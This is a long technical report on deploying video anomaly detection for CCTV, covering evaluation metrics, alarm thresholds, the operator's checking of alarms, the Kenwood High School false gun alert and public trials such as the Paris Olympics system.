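Describing the scene to the model may not solve the problem, as the boxing match that Mumcu and colleagues use as an example shows. If the instruction contains "this is a boxing match", the model may treat all fighting as normal and miss a brawl in the audience. The model also needs the location of the ring. Only five of the 46 conference papers that Mumcu and colleagues counted tested whether a method marked the right part of the picture.

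Street Scene differs from the crime videos in more than its local rules. Its camera angle and changing light also make people harder to detect. Even the autoencoder that ignores position scored 0.61 on Street Scene, higher than any of the general systems, so a lack of location rules can't explain the whole gap. The comparison also didn't include a general model whose instruction contained the street's rules, which a careful owner would try first.

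The main reason to use general models is that they don't need retraining for each site. Ahn and colleagues point out that such retraining takes expertise, powerful hardware and a lot of footage. An owner with 500 cameras may be unable to record and clean three weeks of footage from each.

The two positions concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. A general model is reasonable for finding absolute events across a whole network, but the evidence favours learning from the site to detect jaywalking, illegal parking or walking on the wrong lawn.

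### Learning the site in words

A hybrid system can use a general model to describe scenes while still learning from the site what is normal there. Mumcu and colleagues built such a system, MLLM-EVAD, in October 2025. The model only describes what people and objects are doing, and the system identifies abnormal activity by comparing that description with descriptions of normal footage from the same camera.

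The system first detects and tracks objects and pairs those that are close together. It then crops two pictures of each pair, or of each object on its own, taken about a second apart. The model writes a sentence about them, such as "The person is walking along the sidewalk." Another program converts the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The system keeps a set of normal sentences without near-duplicates. A new sentence r gets the score

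s = 1 − max cos(r, e)

where e runs through the stored sentences and cos measures similarity, with 1 for an identical meaning. A person being pushed along in a large box scored high because no stored sentence resembled that description. The operator sees the new sentence beside its closest normal match, which helps to explain the alarm.

The researchers tested the system on *ComplexVAD*, footage of a busy crossing where the anomalies are mostly unusual interactions, such as someone sitting on a car. It scored 24 for marking the right region and 68 for finding abnormal tracks, compared with 19 and 64 for the best earlier method. Its frame-level AUC was 61, only one point higher than the earlier method's. AnomalyRuler, which takes its rules from ten frames, scored 56.

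Sentences alone leave out details that matter on a street. "A car is driving along the road" fits both directions of traffic, so for Street Scene the researchers added the sentences to T-EVAL's stored tracks. The combined system uses the largest difference in any attribute, so an ordinary description can't cancel out a wrong location. Its frame-level AUC was less than a point higher than T-EVAL's, so the language model contributed little on Street Scene.

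The descriptions can also be wrong. Five people rated explanations of ten abnormal clips from 1 to 5, giving the system's explanations an average of 3.8 and those written by people 4.2. But in one clip, a person hits another on the head with a bat, and the model described two people walking across the crossing together. That description would closely match normal activity and get a low anomaly score. The researchers warn against treating the text as fact and recommend that a person check the output.

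Speed is another obstacle. Each description takes about 0.58 seconds on an A100, an expensive data-centre processor. With ten people in view and one description of each per second, a single camera would need about six of these processors. The researchers don't intend the system for large-scale live use. An owner could instead run it on selected clips, such as those already flagged by a site model that needs less computing power.

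The choice of language model also affects the results. On *ComplexVAD*, the region score was 24 with Gemma 3 but 19 with GPT-4o, whose descriptions tended to include irrelevant details such as the colour of someone's clothes. If a supplier replaces the model, the new model's sentences may differ from the stored ones even when nothing at the site has changed. The owner should have the new model describe the reference footage again before using its scores.

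## Testing the system and setting the threshold

Published tests of video anomaly detection mostly measure how well a system ranks abnormal footage above normal footage. An owner also needs to know how many alarms the system will raise each day, and a system that ranks well can still raise far too many.

### How frame-level AUC works

Suppose a camera in a bank lobby records eight frames, and somebody runs through the lobby in frames 4 to 6.

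| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner in view | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anomaly score | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

With a threshold of 6, the system flags frames 4, 6 and 7. It catches two of the three abnormal frames and raises a false alarm on one of the five normal ones. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all three abnormal frames but raises false alarms on two of the normal ones. The ROC curve plots the share of abnormal frames caught against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under that curve, which is 0.80 here. It also equals the share of pairs of one abnormal and one normal frame in which the abnormal frame has the higher score, here 12 of 15.

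Frame-level AUC does not depend on where in the picture the system found something. If the scores in frames 4 to 6 come from the balloons of a man waiting in the lobby, the AUC is still 0.80, even though the system marked the wrong person every time. Ramachandra and Jones show a real case from Street Scene in which someone opens a car boot in the top left of the picture and the system marks a different place. The frame-level measure counts this as a correct detection with no false alarm.

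### Region and track measures

An older remedy requires the system to mark at least 40 per cent of the abnormal pixels in a frame. Ramachandra and Jones point out that a system can pass by marking the whole frame whenever it detects anything. They therefore introduced two measures with Street Scene that compare boxes instead. The overlap between the system's box and the true box is

overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

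A region counts as detected if a predicted box overlaps it by at least 0.1. A track, meaning all the boxes around one abnormal event from start to finish, counts as detected if the system finds at least 10 per cent of its regions. A predicted box that doesn't overlap any true box by at least 0.1 is a false positive, even if the frame also contains a real anomaly.

In the lobby, the system flags five frames at a threshold of 3.5. If every box surrounds the balloons, the system detects none of the three true regions, misses the track, and produces five false positives in eight frames. If the box in frame 5 surrounds the runner instead, the region detection rate rises to one in three. The track then counts as detected, because one frame in three is more than 10 per cent.

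Ramachandra and Jones made the limits loose on purpose, so that a system wouldn't be penalised for including a shadow or drawing one box around two neighbouring anomalies. An operator also doesn't need the system to find a jaywalker in every frame. But a box that contains the true one still passes with ten times its area, and on a crowded pavement it could hold several people, so a buyer should look at the boxes as well as the scores.

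The published region and track scores are averages over false positive rates from 0 to 1 per frame. Street Scene runs at 15 frames a second, so a rate of 1 per frame means 54,000 false boxes an hour. Many of those boxes would surround the same object in successive frames, but no operator could work with a rate near that. The detection rate at the lowest false positive rates is more useful to an owner than the average.

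### Tests that reward ignoring context

A test with few contextual anomalies can favour the wrong system. Suppose 5 per cent of the abnormal frames depend on context. System A ignores context, so it scores 0.95 on the other abnormal frames and 0.50, which is chance, on the contextual ones. System B scores 0.92 on both. The overall AUCs are

A: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.928
B: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.920

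System A scores higher, even though it can't tell a runner in the bank from a runner on the track. Ramachandra and colleagues made the same criticism of real datasets in 2020. Most single-scene collections other than Street Scene had so few location-dependent anomalies that methods lost little by ignoring location.

Pan and colleagues removed scene-dependent anomalies from NWPU Campus by hand when they tested INTERACT, their system for detecting unusual relations between people and objects. They explain that many of the dataset's anomalies are tied to specific locations or surroundings, and that they selected clips "to reduce this bias". They kept all 118 normal test videos but dropped almost half of the abnormal ones, although only four of the 28 event classes are officially scene-dependent. Either those four classes are common in the test videos, or the selection also removed events that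 are abnormal everywhere.

The choice is reasonable for testing relations, and Pan and colleagues state it openly. They also warn that INTERACT's AUC of 72.4 on these clips is not comparable with the 76.9 that another system reached on the full test set. But an owner who allows cyclists on the road and not on the plaza needs to test what they call a bias, and the 72.4 doesn't show whether INTERACT would work for that owner. They leave scene-aware versions to future work.

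### Scores pooled from many videos

The usual AUC also compares frames from different videos. In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee (2026) found that both frames came from the same video in only 0.07 to 0.39 per cent of comparisons across four common benchmarks. They then trained classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score and so cannot indicate when anything happened. The best still reached AUCs of 81.4 to 97.2, depending on the benchmark.

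Those benchmarks suit systems that learn from videos labelled normal or abnormal. The problem is smaller for some systems that learn only from normal footage. When Song and Lee replaced one such system's scores on ShanghaiTech with the average for each video, its AUC fell from 88.6 to 61.9, so the original result had depended heavily on timing within the videos.

A high pooled AUC can partly reflect differences between cameras. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) found that every model they examined on the normal footage in UCF-Crime gave systematically different scores to videos with different recording properties, such as resolution or colour. They warn that such a model could raise false alarms constantly on some cameras and miss events on others.

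Small differences in AUC may also be due to chance. Abdulaziz and Bondarev repeatedly resampled the test videos at random and recalculated the scores. Among models built on the same kind of pretrained features, they could not reliably confirm leads of less than a point, the size researchers usually report, so a buyer can ignore such leads.

### Results that don't carry over to a new site

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested how well a detector works when the camera changes. The detector compares each frame with normal frames from one dataset and flags those that resemble none of them. Its average AUC was 0.704 on test footage from the same dataset and 0.499, no better than chance, on three other datasets. DINOv2, the pretrained network with the best results on the original dataset, had the worst results on the others.

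This detector was deliberately simple. It judges single frames and has no training beyond its stored examples, so the size of the drop may not apply to better systems. But the cause is general. When the stored examples come from one walkway, everything on another walkway looks unfamiliar, including ordinary pedestrians.

Even at a single site, a system can perform differently on acted and real events. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) used footage of 53 real thefts supplied by a US shop and 898 thefts that researchers acted out there. The best system, which analyses body posture, reached an AUC of 88.1 on the acted thefts and 61.4 on the real ones. Training it on nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping raised its AUC on the real thefts only to 63.2. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in cameras,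 layout and shoppers' behaviour, since the real thefts were spread over two years.

### From a test score to alarms per day

Suppose an owner has 100 cameras and the system scores their footage in 10-second clips. Each camera produces 8,640 clips a day, so the network produces 864,000. Nearly all of them are normal, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent gives about 864 false alarms a day. Each camera would then raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, close to the "roughly once every three hours" that *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives for other data in 10-second intervals.

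If five real events occur and the system catches four, its precision is

4 / (4 + 864) = 0.5 per cent

An operator who needs a minute for each alarm would spend more than 14 hours on one day's alarms. To keep false alarms to 20 a day, the false alarm rate has to be 20 / 864,000, or about 0.0023 per cent. If the system still caught four events, 4 of its 24 alarms (17 per cent) would be right. But with a threshold high enough to reach that rate, the system may miss some of those four events.

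AUC is almost no guide to performance at a false-positive rate as low as 0.0023 per cent, because the part of the ROC curve below that rate can contribute at most 0.000023 to the area. Two systems could both have an AUC of 0.990 even if one catches most events at that rate and the other catches none.

Precision measured on a benchmark is misleading too, because anomalies are far more common in benchmarks than in real footage. A system that catches 80 per cent of abnormal clips with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent has a precision of 99.9 per cent if half the test clips are abnormal. On the 100 cameras, the same system at the same threshold has a precision of 0.5 per cent.

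The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one alarm. Rashidi's detector raised about 26,000 false alarms an hour when set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames, even on footage from its own dataset. That figure assumes 10 frames a second and counts every flagged frame as a separate alarm, whereas a real system would merge neighbouring flagged frames into one alarm.

In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) merged flagged frames into alarms. They counted an alarm as correct if the time it shared with a real event was at least 20 per cent of the total time the two covered together. On NWPU Campus, three posture-based systems had frame-level AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 and found 54 to 62 per cent of the events, but just under 10 per cent of their alarms were correct. Smoothing the scores and dropping very brief alarms raised this precision by at most one percentage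 point. Precision would be much lower still at a real site, where anomalies are far rarer.

### Ways to choose a threshold

Research papers often use the threshold at which the false alarm rate equals the share of anomalies missed. For the three posture-based systems on NWPU Campus, both rates were about 41 per cent. At that rate, a system checking 864,000 clips a day would raise about 350,000 false alarms.

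Yao and colleagues compared two formulas for choosing a threshold in the shop. The usual one, F1, balances precision P against recall R, the share of anomalies caught. The other adds specificity S, the share of normal footage that triggers no alarm:

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R)
H = 3 / (1/P + 1/R + 1/S)

H did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. But S hardly changes in the range that matters to an owner, rising only from 0.999 with 864 false alarms a day to 0.99998 with 20. Both formulas therefore depend on P, which is meaningful only if anomalies are about as rare in the test footage as at the site.

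The threshold is simpler to set from the number of false alarms that operators can handle. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a way to do this without knowing what the scores mean. The owner keeps the scores of a large set of normal clips and counts how many are at least as high as a new clip's score. With 9,999 normal clips and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the system raises an alarm only if that count is nine or fewer. The method works with any anomaly score, but it assumes that new normal clips come from the same conditions as the stored ones, so a set from July doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate in December.

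The target also determines how much normal footage the owner needs. Suppose the owner sets the threshold at the highest score among m normal clips. To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than α, the owner needs

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives 299 as the number of samples needed for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its formula gives 2,995 clips for a rate of 0.1 per cent and about 129,000 for 0.0023 per cent. The clips have to be independent and typical of the site. A hundred clips of the same parked van count for little more than one, so in practice the owner needs more clips than the formula gives.

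For a dangerous event such as fire, the owner may prefer to fix the miss rate instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets the threshold from the scores of known fire and smoke images, without limiting the false alarm rate. To keep the average miss rate below 5 per cent, the method needs at least 19 examples; with fewer, every image triggers an alarm. Most examples of rare events in surveillance would have to be acted, and the shop's results suggest that a threshold based on acted thefts could miss many real ones.

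### One threshold or many

When the whole network shares one threshold, the average number of false alarms per camera can hide the few cameras that produce most of them. Of the 864 false alarms, five cameras above busy crossings might produce 800, while the other 95 produce 64. The average of 8.6 per camera would describe neither group well. A shared threshold can also miss real incidents at quiet locations. A fall in a quiet stairwell may score higher than anything that camera has recorded and still not reach a threshold that suits the crossings.

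A separate threshold for each camera corrects both errors, but it can hide poor image quality. If a failing lamp makes the image flicker, the flicker produces high scores, and the owner raises the threshold until the alarms stop. The camera then seems to work properly, although a real event may no longer score high enough to trigger an alarm. Setting the thresholds so that every camera has the same false alarm rate also means that the operator spends as much time on an empty storeroom as on a station entrance.

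Setting a separate threshold for each time slot can hide the hours of greatest risk. Suppose a camera outside a bar raises many false alarms at closing time, when people shout, hug and run for taxis. Raising the threshold for that hour removes most of them, but it also causes the system to miss some fights, which are most likely at that hour. Alarm counts then look similar across the night even though the risk is higher at closing time.

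Setting more thresholds also requires more footage. The table shows the minimum recording time for a false alarm rate of 0.0023 per cent, calculated from the 129,000 clips.

| Thresholds | Minimum recording time |
|---|---|
| One for all 100 cameras | 4 hours of the whole network |
| One per camera | 15 days |
| Two per camera, for day and night | 30 days |
| One per camera for each hour of the day | About a year |
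| One per camera for each hour of the week | About 7 years |

Four hours of footage isn't enough because it can't represent the whole week. Collecting enough footage to set a separate threshold for every hour of the week would take seven years, which is too long to wait, so a supplier who offers this must either borrow footage from other hours or accept a much less certain false alarm rate. Two thresholds per camera are a sensible starting point, with fewer if several cameras have similar views.

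Owners also have to decide when to change a threshold. In the shop study, recalculating it after every model update improved the scores by only 1 to 2 per cent and made the false alarm rate fluctuate considerably. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed threshold. The industrial study advises considering recalibration after a change of detector, camera or lighting, or when the scores of normal samples shift. An owner can follow both recommendations by leaving the threshold alone during routine updates and considering recalibration after one of these changes.

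### An acceptance test

Before the test, the owner should write down how many false alarms a day are acceptable, which events the system must catch and how the supplier will set the threshold. The supplier should then fix the threshold using one set of footage and never see the footage used for the test.

The owner first runs the system on several days of ordinary footage from the site, from every camera if possible, and counts alarms rather than flagged frames. This is an easy way to reject a system that raises hundreds of alarms on a normal day, even if it scores well on a public benchmark.

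The next test uses paired clips of the same act in two contexts. A volunteer runs along the path outside the bank and then through the lobby, or crosses the open lawn and then the closed one, in the same clothes and at the same speed. The system passes a pair only if it raises an alarm for the abnormal clip and not for the normal one. A system that ignores context will tend to treat both clips alike and fail the pair, even though half its answers are right. If a system passes all of 20 independent pairs, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that it would pass at least 86 per cent of similar ones. The swapped-label test can check rules that depend on the time without volunteers having to work at night.

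The owner then repeats the count of false alarms for nights and event days. If the site has matches, public holidays or fire drills, the count should include one of each, with a separate total. A monthly average would hide a match day with 300 false alarms, because 29 quiet days could bring it down to about ten a day.

The system then runs live in a silent trial, recording its alarms for reviewers to check later instead of sending them to the operators. A four-week trial covers each day of the week four times and produces about 24 million clips from 100 cameras. At 20 false alarms a day, the reviewers would have about 560 to check. They should note what triggered each one, because Ramachandra and colleagues recommend judging the quality of false alarms as well as their number. A system is easier to trust if its false alarms show something unusual, such as a man carrying a ladder through the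 lobby, than if they show an empty corner.

A silent trial is much worse at finding missed events than false alarms. With five real events in 864,000 clips, a random sample of 1,000 clips has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing any of them. The owner should instead compare the alarms with the incident log and have volunteers perform a few agreed events on unannounced days.

Finally, the owner lists the alarms camera by camera. If the network's 20 false alarms a day were spread evenly, each camera would have five or six in four weeks. Fifteen or more at one camera would be very unlikely by chance, so someone should look for a reflection, a flag or a busy doorway in its view. A camera with no alarms may cover a quiet place, but a volunteer should still walk through its view and do something that ought to trigger one. Counts per camera don't show which groups of people the system flags,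 so the owner has to check that separately.

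## Checking an alarm before anyone acts on it

An anomaly score above the threshold means only that something differs from the system's model of normality. Suppose an alarm reports someone running in a bank lobby. If the operator sees a man lifting a box, the system misclassified the action. If staff are running in a fire drill, the system detected the running correctly, but nobody entered the drill in its calendar. If a customer is chasing a friend who forgot a wallet, the event is unusual for a bank but needs no response.

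How long an operator has to check an alarm depends on the event. A reported gun must be checked within a minute or two, while an illegally parked car can wait. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed five US police officers. Three of them separated events that need a live alert from those that matter only in a later investigation. One officer put skateboarding in the second group. The officers also said that the driver of a parked vehicle could be making a delivery or preparing for a crime, and that a gathering acceptable in a public place might be suspicious on private property. An operator therefore often needs facts that the clip doesn't contain.

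### What each method can show

Ideally, the operator's screen shows the clip from a few seconds before the alarm, a box around the person or object, the reason for the alarm, and the normal activity the system used for comparison. Any system that stores video can supply the clip, but whether it can supply the rest depends on how it calculates the anomaly score.

| Method | Marked region | Reason | Norm for comparison |
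|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Area named in the rule | The condition that held | The rule |
| Learned regions | Box around the object | Region, class, direction and speed | Typical examples from that region |
| Stored tracks or sentences | Box around the object | The detail that differs most | The closest normal example |
| Autoencoder | Patches with large errors | Only the size of the error | None an operator can read |
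| Whole clip compared with the calendar | None | Poor match with the time label | The time label |
| Vision-language model without site footage | Only if a detector adds boxes | A sentence | General knowledge or a typed rule |
| Object detector | Box around the object | Object type and confidence | None |

If a model writes the reason for an alarm after another program has calculated the score, the reason may be fluent but describe something that had no effect on the score. In the system that Mumcu and colleagues built, the score is calculated from the model's sentence, so the operator sees the basis of the alarm. The sentence can still be wrong, as it was when the model described an attack with a bat as two people walking, so the operator has to watch the clip with either kind of system.

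### How well people judge footage

Eleven control rooms in a 2005 survey had between 27 and 520 cameras per operator and displayed up to 175 feeds at once. One officer described to Zhou and colleagues searching three or four hours of footage for 15 seconds of video, afraid to blink. Alarms take over part of this search, leaving the operator to judge one clip at a time.

Untrained viewers predicted fights and vandalism as well as trained CCTV operators did in a 2004 study by Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, *What happens next?*. The study used 100 real scenes from CCTV cameras in British towns and cities. Eighteen led to fights or vandalism, and another 18 resembled them as closely as possible. Without these lookalikes, a viewer could have scored well just by picking out the rougher streets.

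The experiment is more like checking alarms than watching 175 feeds overnight. But almost one scene in five led to a crime, a far higher share than most operators will ever see. The scenes also came from many places, so the professionals probably had little chance to use what they knew about a particular site, such as which door the night staff use.

Experience may affect how people judge a scene. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013) compared the eye movements of CCTV operators and novices as they judged how suspicious a scene was. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, Howard suggests that operators choose to take in more of the scene before deciding, to reduce ambiguity. If so, a screen that requires an answer within five seconds would remove some of the benefit of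 experience. However, there is no correct answer to check a suspiciousness rating against, so even a careful rating can be wrong.

### What a written explanation adds

Zhou and colleagues also built a tool that explains what it flags in video from patrol robots. A detector draws boxes around people and vehicles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that accepts video, analyzes overlapping clips of about ten seconds. Gemini returns a type of event, a description, a reason and a confidence level (high, medium or low). The officer sees these beside a still frame and can click the frame to jump to the start of the event.

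Nine police officers tried the tool in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes. In one task, they had 15 minutes to separate real events from false alarms in footage from one shift. Six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and six welcomed the explanations even when they were imperfect. One officer said a wrong alert still saved time because it led straight to the clip.

These are opinions about the whole tool. The researchers did not compare officers' decisions with and without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations made anyone more accurate. The explanations could even mislead officers. One officer proposed relying more on high-confidence detections and double-checking low-confidence ones, but the model assigns its own confidence level and the tool passes it on unchanged. Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which language models estimated their own uncertainty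 reasonably well. An owner should test this on local alarms by counting how many high-confidence ones were correct.

The still frame has a similar weakness, because the tool picks the frame with the most distinct objects, and on a busy pavement that frame may come before or after the theft.

On 20 videos of acted events, the tool found 66 per cent of the abnormal segments, and 47 per cent of the segments it flagged were abnormal. Gemini without the additions found 36 per cent, but 70 per cent of its flags were right. The researchers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer abnormal segments. Their figures imply that the tool flagged about a third of normal segments, or about 36 false alarms per hour of video. On a quiet CCTV camera, almost every flag would be false, and the operator would spend most of their time dismissing them.

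Zhou and colleagues expect the interface to work with any time-stamped video, including CCTV. The officers wanted to know the reason for an alarm and reach the right clip quickly, and CCTV operators probably will too. The detection figures are less likely to apply to CCTV, because the camera was moving, actors performed the events on a single campus, and many of the missed events were brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture. A fixed camera could also allow a comparison with what normally happens at that spot, which the tool lacks.

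### Trusting alarms too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting an alarm without properly checking it. Alarm fatigue is the opposite failure, where people stop responding to any alarms after seeing many false ones. Four of the nine officers worried about the legal risks of relying too heavily on AI-selected evidence. Zhou and colleagues note that false alarms and unexplained reasoning reduce trust in alerting systems.

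Even a steady, careful operator can't make up for a badly set threshold. Suppose the operator confirms 90 per cent of real events and mistakenly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 cameras, the stricter threshold produced 24 alarms a day, four of them real. The operator would pass on an average of 3.6 real events and 2 false alarms, so 64 per cent of responses would be justified. With the looser threshold, which produced 868 alarms, the operator would pass on the same 3.6 real events but about 86 false alarms, and only 4 per cent of responses would be justified. These figures assume that the operator checks the last alarm of the day as carefully as the first.

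Counting correct decisions won't reveal alarm fatigue, because an operator who dismisses all 868 alarms without looking at them is still right 99.5 per cent of the time. The owner can measure attention better by adding test clips of known events to the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching guards or police. Twenty clips give only a rough estimate, since an operator who catches 18 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

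### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, staff at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, dismissed a gun alarm in about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, is an object detector that flags visible guns regardless of context and has no model of what is normal at a school. How people handled the alarm is also relevant to systems that do use context.

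Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating crisps while waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had led to the alert, The Banner reported. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the company's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. According to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

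The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 19:05–19:06 | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
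| 19:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Under the school system's procedure, principals receive alerts only for information, and safety staff decide whether to call the police. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after police had said the grounds were clear.

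By then, an alert that three reviewers had rejected had become a report of an armed person. Officers arrived with guns drawn. In Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Allen described being made to kneel and being handcuffed. The lawsuit alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers.

False alerts were routine in the county. Matthews reports that the inspector general found the company's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts to the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes by the software.

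The school system and the company said the technology had worked as intended. A county councilman said officials had also shown him cases in which it helped prevent bad outcomes, though the public statement describes none. The inspector general found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race as an input. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this finding. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prove that errors affect everyone equally.

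The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and replacing text messages with the company's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The office could not confirm that the original training took place, because nobody supplied attendance records. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the school system says that it retrained all administrators in November 2025 and will adopt the recommendations. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page *Omnilert*, the students want a court to ban the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

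### Authority, records and feedback

When a reviewer dismisses an alarm, everyone who received it has to treat it as dismissed. At Kenwood, the cancellation closed the alarm in the software but did not clear it from the principal's phone. A cancellation notice should replace the image on every screen, including one where somebody has enlarged it, and anyone who wants to ask for police should first have to check the alarm's status with the reviewer.

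The owner could also withhold alerts from everyone else until the reviewer confirms them. At Kenwood this would have delayed a warning by about two minutes, which is a long time if the gun is real. The delay is a fair reason to alert a few people immediately, provided the message is clearly labelled as unconfirmed and keeps that label when forwarded.

The record of each dismissal should include the clip, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's name, the time taken and a reason. The reason matters most because the right correction depends on the type of error.

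| What the reviewer found | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The system misread the picture | It took a bag for a gun | The detector |
| The event is normal in this context | Staff ran during a drill | The calendar, rule or reference footage |
| The event is unusual but harmless | A man carried balloons through the lobby | The list of exempt activities |
| The event is real but not urgent | A car parked illegally | Who receives the alarm, and when |
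| The picture doesn't settle it | A figure stood in the dark | The lighting or camera position |

A second reviewer should judge a sample of the dismissed clips without seeing the first decision. Dee and Hogg evaluated a program in a similar way in *Is it interesting?*, by comparing its judgements of surveillance footage with people's. If two reviewers often disagree about the same kind of clip, the site probably needs a clearer rule before a new threshold.

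The owner can then use the record to adjust the threshold, but this cannot fix every error. Raising it to prevent alarms during fire drills, for example, would also hide a real intruder who runs through the lobby on another day. A run of dismissals also doesn't show that all of a camera's alarms are false. Even if the last 59 were false, up to 5 per cent of its alarms could still be real, at 95 per cent confidence.

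A record of dismissed alarms also omits the events that never set off an alarm. Matthews reports that a student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun. No court has ruled on that claim. Before raising a threshold to reduce operators' workload, an owner should replay the site's fixed set of test clips at the new setting.

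## Results from trials in public places

Most public trials have used simpler systems than those in the research papers. These systems were set to detect specific events, such as a person entering a closed area or throwing a punch. To account for place, people drew zones on the camera image. To account for time, they used a timer or a schedule for switching alerts on and off. None of the trials below is known to have scored behaviour against what was normal in its own site's footage for each place and hour, although the Charlotte system learned how many people to expect at each hour. The trials are therefore better evidence about alarms in daily use than about contextual scoring.

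| Trial | Dates | Events sought | Cameras | Evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris region and Cannes | April to December 2024 | Eight types, including entry to closed areas, crowding and abandoned objects | About 800 | A committee created by law |
| Willesden Green, London | October 2022 to September 2023 | 11 groups, including people on the track, long waits and fare evasion | 24 | The transport authority's own team |
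| Mannheim | Since December 2018 | Movements such as blows and kicks | 40 by February 2025 | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Hamburg | Since July 2023 | Blows, kicks, shoves, groups of onlookers | 4 in the first test | Hamburg's authorities |
| Kottbusser Tor, Berlin | Since August 2026 | Violent or "suspicious" movements | About 30 | Too recent for results |
| Campus near Charlotte | Runs of 21 hours and one week | Unusual behaviour, prohibited objects, unusual numbers of people | 16 | The system's developers |

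### The French Olympic trial

France allowed live video analysis at large sports and cultural events until March 2025, and a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux evaluated the trial. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), covers 33 events in about 70 places. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics. Cannes, the only town to take part, used a product from Videtics. The contracts totalled about €0.89 million.

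For each camera, staff chose the events to detect, drew the zones and set limits, such as five people per square metre. The software did not continue to learn from the footage. An alert showed the camera, the time and the type of event but didn't mark what had triggered it, so the operator had to search the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced by one.

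The table gives the results by event type. RATP's figures come from the Olympics. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, so their figures come from the Paralympics. SNCF's figures, except those for crowding, cover six events.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a closed area | RATP | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Entry to a closed area | SNCF | 893 | 660 | 74% |
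| Crowd density | RATP | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics only | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police | 2 | 2 | 100% |

An alert counts as correct if the software found what it was set up to find, even if that was a maintenance worker allowed on the track. RATP's staff passed only 14 of their 2,085 alerts during the Olympics (0.7 per cent) to the security control room.

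SNCF's figures for abandoned objects show the same gap. During the Olympics, 168 of its 270 abandoned-object alerts were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture, puddles or reflections for luggage. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 that SNCF considered relevant. SNCF also reported that more than 80 per cent of its 989 Olympic alerts of all types were correct, but its other counts contradict this. The reported rate would require at least 685 correct alerts about closed areas, and SNCF counted only 660 across all six events.

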